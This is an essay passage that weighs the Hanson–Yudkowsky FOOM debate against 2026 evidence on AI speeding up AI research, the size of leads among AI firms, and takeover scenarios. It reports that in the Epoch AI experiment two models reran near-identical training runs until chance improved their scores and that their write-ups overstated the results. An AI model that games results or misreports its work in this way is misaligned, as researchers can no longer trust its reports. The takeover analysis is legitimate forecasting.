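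AI has been much less successful when it has to do the whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results.

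On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that seemed to have prior knowledge of the human paper, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also failed to match it, so both having the ideas and carrying them out were difficult.

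This result comes from a single demanding task. Published methods are the ideas that worked, so many human researchers with the same budget would probably have fallen short of them too. The result is also consistent with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". AI can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the problems and check the answers. Those people are now the part of the loop that the tools do not replace, as the programmers' brains were in Engelbart's laboratory. Unlike Engelbart's tools, though, AI already does some of the thinking, and the doubling at Anthropic, if METR is right about its cause, is good evidence that this makes the feedback much stronger.

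### When faster progress sustains itself

A team can double its speed without being in a self-sustaining loop. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyzed what such a loop would require if AI did all the research on AI software and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their counterpart of k is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Better software means more or better AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the speed of research. But the next doubling takes more work because the easiest ideas have already been found.

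If r is 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 2 that is about 0.71, so progress keeps accelerating until it meets some limit. With r = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long, so progress keeps slowing down, but it does not die out as the reaction does in a reactor with k below 1. Eth and Davidson thought the evidence from past software research made an r above 1 plausible.

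Experiments could raise that threshold. If they matter as much as labor, as in Cotra's simple model, and the number of chips is fixed, doubling AI labor speeds up research by only about 1.4 times. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 2. But more efficient software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need, which would bring the threshold back down. Much of the disagreement about a software explosion is therefore about how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

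METR's result does not settle whether r is high enough. Cotra points out that ideas get harder to find and the human staff grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at twice its old pace. After a single boost from AI, Anthropic's pace should have begun to fall back, so a lasting doubling is some evidence that newer models are adding to the boost. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis behind that finding is redacted.

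A comparison of two periods cannot show whether the gains compound, and neither could the check that Engelbart planned after his first year. To show that, METR would need to find that the speed-up rises from one generation of models to the next without faster growth in chips or staff. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. The increase is consistent with compounding gains, but it is well within METR's margin of error.

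## How far one team can outrun the rest of the world

A team can speed up its own work a great deal and still gain little on everyone else, because most of the progress it uses happens elsewhere. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that this dependence would have kept Engelbart from becoming UberTool, but disagreed about whether it would also hold back an AI.

### Why Engelbart could not have pulled ahead

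In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson doubts that seeing a demonstration of modern tools through time travel would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" besides a few key ones. These small insights usually build up in a large community of toolmakers and users. Someone who knows that a word processor should have windows and a mouse still has to work out how fast the pointer should move, what "undo" should undo and hundreds of similar details. Many of these problems appear only when people use the program for work its designers never imagined. Engelbart's laboratory, with a staff of 18 to 45, could find only some of them. He had partly foreseen this, since he planned to give outsiders the means to make their own tools.

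Yudkowsky had less faith in large groups. He pointed to the Windows Vista shutdown menu, which 43 people at Microsoft helped shape over more than a year of debate. The menu took a couple of hundred lines of code and looked unimpressive, and he thought one outstanding designer could have done better. His own reason for thinking Engelbart could not have pulled ahead was arithmetical.

Suppose a team makes 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside. If the team becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. After ten years, it would be about 18 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been. To double its overall pace, it would have to become 101 times as productive. A team that made half the progress it used would have to become three times as productive.

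The 1% was an illustration, and the right figure for Engelbart depends on what one counts. Around 1968 his laboratory probably made a large share of the world's progress in editing text on a screen, but it did not make its own computers. It also had to wait for others to make cheaper terminals before many customers could use the graphics in NLS.

Secrecy would not have helped much. Many companies keep their methods secret and sell only the products, but Yudkowsky thought this usually gives them one small advantage on top of technology they share with everyone else. The rest of the world might have a thousand times as many brains as the company. A 0.5% edge is also easy to lose, since companies and universities routinely waste more than 10% of their own scientists' potential by putting obstacles in their way. A team with a modest edge also can't count on investors to help it grow quickly.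 Yudkowsky's example was Warren Buffett, who had long earned better returns than the economy as a whole. Investors could have given him hundreds of billions of dollars once his record ruled out luck, but his company grew mostly by reinvesting its own gains.

### Bringing the outside work inside

Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be different if UberTool were a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work done by the rest of the world. In his arithmetic, such an AI could go from producing 1% of the progress it uses toward producing 100%. It could also make up for a shortage of brains by running more copies of itself. Hanson had already questioned this kind of self-sufficiency in his reply to the reader who contrasted a self-improving AI with the computer mouse.

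Hanson had long believed that futurists exaggerate independence. In *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky means economic self-sufficiency), Hanson (1999) argued that a worldwide division of labor had made people rich and that they were unlikely to give it up soon. He posted parts of the essay on Overcoming Bias soon after Yudkowsky's reply about Engelbart. The cells of the body make most of what they need, and small tribes once did too. Hanson suspected that many futurists unthinkingly assume a return to that kind of self-sufficiency when they predict self-sufficient space colonies, factories in a box that can make anything, or one small group that suddenly outgrows the world. He noted that hardly anyone wants self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica, even though they would be easier to build than colonies in space.

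Hanson wrote that for a small group to take over the world through one technology, progress in that technology must depend only on advances within it, and the group must be able to keep producing those advances at will. The advances alone must also be enough to give the group power over everyone else. He granted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but said that small groups that trade with the rest of the world were too, and that they remained far ahead of the isolated ones.

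This is a good argument against a project that cuts itself off, but a weaker one against a project that uses outside work without sharing all of its own. A reader replied that the real concern was companies like Google, which draw on everyone else's work but keep some of the tools they build to themselves. They give up only the money they could have made by selling those tools. Such a company can depend on the world for chips, electricity and published research and still get ahead, as long as its rivals cannot get what it keeps private.

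Hanson's forecast that software would become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass Turing's test of humanlike conversation has held up poorly. A single language model can now hold a conversation, write programs and prove theorems. Hanson underestimated how many skills would fit into one program, and Yudkowsky's scenario depends on a program of that kind. But such a program, or the company that owns it, may still need suppliers.

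### What decides the size of a lead

Hanson approached the question more systematically in "Friendliness Factors", a post of November 16, 2008, which he and Yudkowsky later reprinted. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone, and listed the factors that determine how far the best will be ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor.

Information leaks reduce a team's lead because competitors copy whatever works best. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life. Interdependence also reduces a lead, because when firms buy inputs from one another, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. "Lumpy" design increases a lead. A design is lumpy if its quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones, so one firm can get far ahead by getting those few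 right.

The argument about thousands of small insights is, in effect, that tools are not lumpy, meaning that no single insight adds much to their quality. Suppose a product's quality is the number of design choices its makers get right, and that each choice is a coin toss. With four choices, the average score is 2, and one firm in sixteen scores 4, twice the average. With 10,000 choices, the average is 5,000, and an equally lucky firm scores only about 1.5% above average.

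But a large number of choices evens out only luck. A firm with a 60% chance of making each choice correctly will get about 6,000 out of 10,000 right, and no average competitor will match that by chance. If an AI were somewhat better than people at every small choice, the need for thousands of insights would work in its favor. Hanson's argument is strong against a team with one brilliant idea and weaker against a mind that is better in general. Even that mind would have to find out which choices were right, and with ordinary tools, the large community of users Hanson describes discovers much of this.

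Yudkowsky proposed several more factors, including recursivity, or how quickly output becomes input for the next round. Recursivity matters because it can turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. If one developer is two months ahead of another and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 12% more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same two-month lead makes the leader four times as capable.

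### AI developers in 2026

Among the largest AI companies, the leads that outsiders can see are short. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google's new model ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model roughly matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. Three weeks earlier, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place.

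Research results have been similarly close. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI released its result on October 26, and the New York Times covered it in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm on October 16 without human input. At that point OpenAI had published nothing for it to copy. The companies may have learned from each other's earlier work through the leaks Hanson describes, or similar methods and similar amounts of computing may have led them to the same result independently.

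AI companies also depend heavily on suppliers. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. UberTool's plan to stay closed would not work for a company with commitments this large, because it has to sell its models or keep finding investors. Its suppliers can also sell to its rivals.

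Suppliers and governments can also slow a developer down. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot rents computing power abroad. According to unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Some Chinese researchers are trying to get better performance from domestic hardware. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes a test, built by a Shenzhen institute, that makes it easier to use AI to write fast low-level programs for Huawei's chips. Clark thinks this will help China develop its own form of self-improving AI. If so, AI could eventually reduce a developer's dependence on foreign chips.

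Other evidence favors Yudkowsky. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, it was available only to selected users, and the Claude model that refuted the hypothesis was internal. Companies can therefore do their own research with models that their competitors cannot buy. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment also favor him, since a company that hides evidence to avoid helping its rivals must believe it knows something useful that they do not. Hanson's reader had worried about this kind of one-way arrangement in 2008.

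Public rankings could miss a private lead for a while. But if one company had built a very large one by 2025, its later releases would probably have been much better than everyone else's, unless it was still holding back its best work. So far, the visible record fits Hanson's expectation better. It is weaker evidence about a period of much faster growth, when a lead of a few months could matter far more.

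### Later verdicts on the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, is the most detailed scoring of the debate. It compares how surprised a believer in each man's views would have been by the following 15 years, and puts Hanson slightly ahead. It quotes the sentence about thousands of small insights but does not discuss Engelbart's laboratory.

Yudkowsky does better on two points. He dismissed Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and he expected AI to arrive before simulations of individual human brains. Hanson does better on several questions that affect how far one team can get ahead. He expected AI designs to converge, which would make improvements easy to transfer between systems, while Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs to keep improvements local. Most leading systems now use variants of one design, the transformer. Yudkowsky also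 guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, but progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power.

The post also sides with Hanson in thinking that AI advances through many small insights. Yudkowsky thought that roughly ten insights, and possibly only one or two, might separate existing AI from superhuman AI. The post cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. Its verdict on sharing needs a qualification, because common designs make an improvement useful to rivals, which also gives its owner a reason to hide it. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected technical barriers to keep improvements local, but by 2026 secrecy was the more important barrier.

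Yudkowsky, however, said in a 2021 written exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that he had come off better than Hanson in the debate. His main evidence was that AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, had surprised people with Hanson's outlook. AlphaGo Zero, a related program, surpassed all human players at Go in 2017 without studying any human games, so it did not need the many small insights about Go that people had accumulated over centuries. But Go has fixed rules and lets a program practice against itself without limit. Language models, which are far more general, learn from a large fraction of everything people have written.

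This dispute was also about foom in general, not Engelbart. Christiano has since argued that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looks even less plausible than it did in 2008, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars. He sees the question now as whether a company worth $10 trillion could grow explosively to $300 trillion. A $10 trillion company would start with a much larger share of the world's brains and money than Engelbart had, so Yudkowsky's 1% figure would no longer apply.

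Hanson has continued to expect the whole economy to share in growth. In a later summary quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he predicts that the world economy will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries that lasts about a decade, after which it might double every few months or faster. He bases this on past growth trends and notes that single innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy. In 2019 he told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, partly because people would understand the problem better later.

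Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the fullest recent case for a breakthrough by a small team. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different approach, closer to how the brain learns, will. Once that approach does anything impressive, he thinks it may need only 0–30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, and training it may take no more than a single gaming graphics card. He thinks this step would take two years at most and might happen within one training run. In February 2026, he told Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he no longer says language models will "plateau", since they keep improving in some respects, but he still expected them to fall short of the brain in others.

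Engelbart's failure has little bearing on Byrnes's scenario. Byrnes expects the sudden rise even if AI does nothing to improve itself, because it would come from one discovery and not from tools that help to make better tools. In Hanson's terms, Byrnes thinks the design of intelligence is extremely lumpy. His main evidence is that people invented farming, science and computers with the same basic brain design. Hanson replied in the original debate that people became powerful by accumulating knowledge over many generations. The brain shows that one design can learn almost anything, but most of that knowledge took a civilization to discover. A new AI could read what that civilization has written, so Hanson's reply weakens Byrnes's case but doesn't refute it.

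Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with such large potential profits. But he compares the missing insight to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, and points out that a hard problem can have a simple solution. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026. If AI can now find insights of that kind, the companies with the most computing power may well find the next approach to AI before a small team does.
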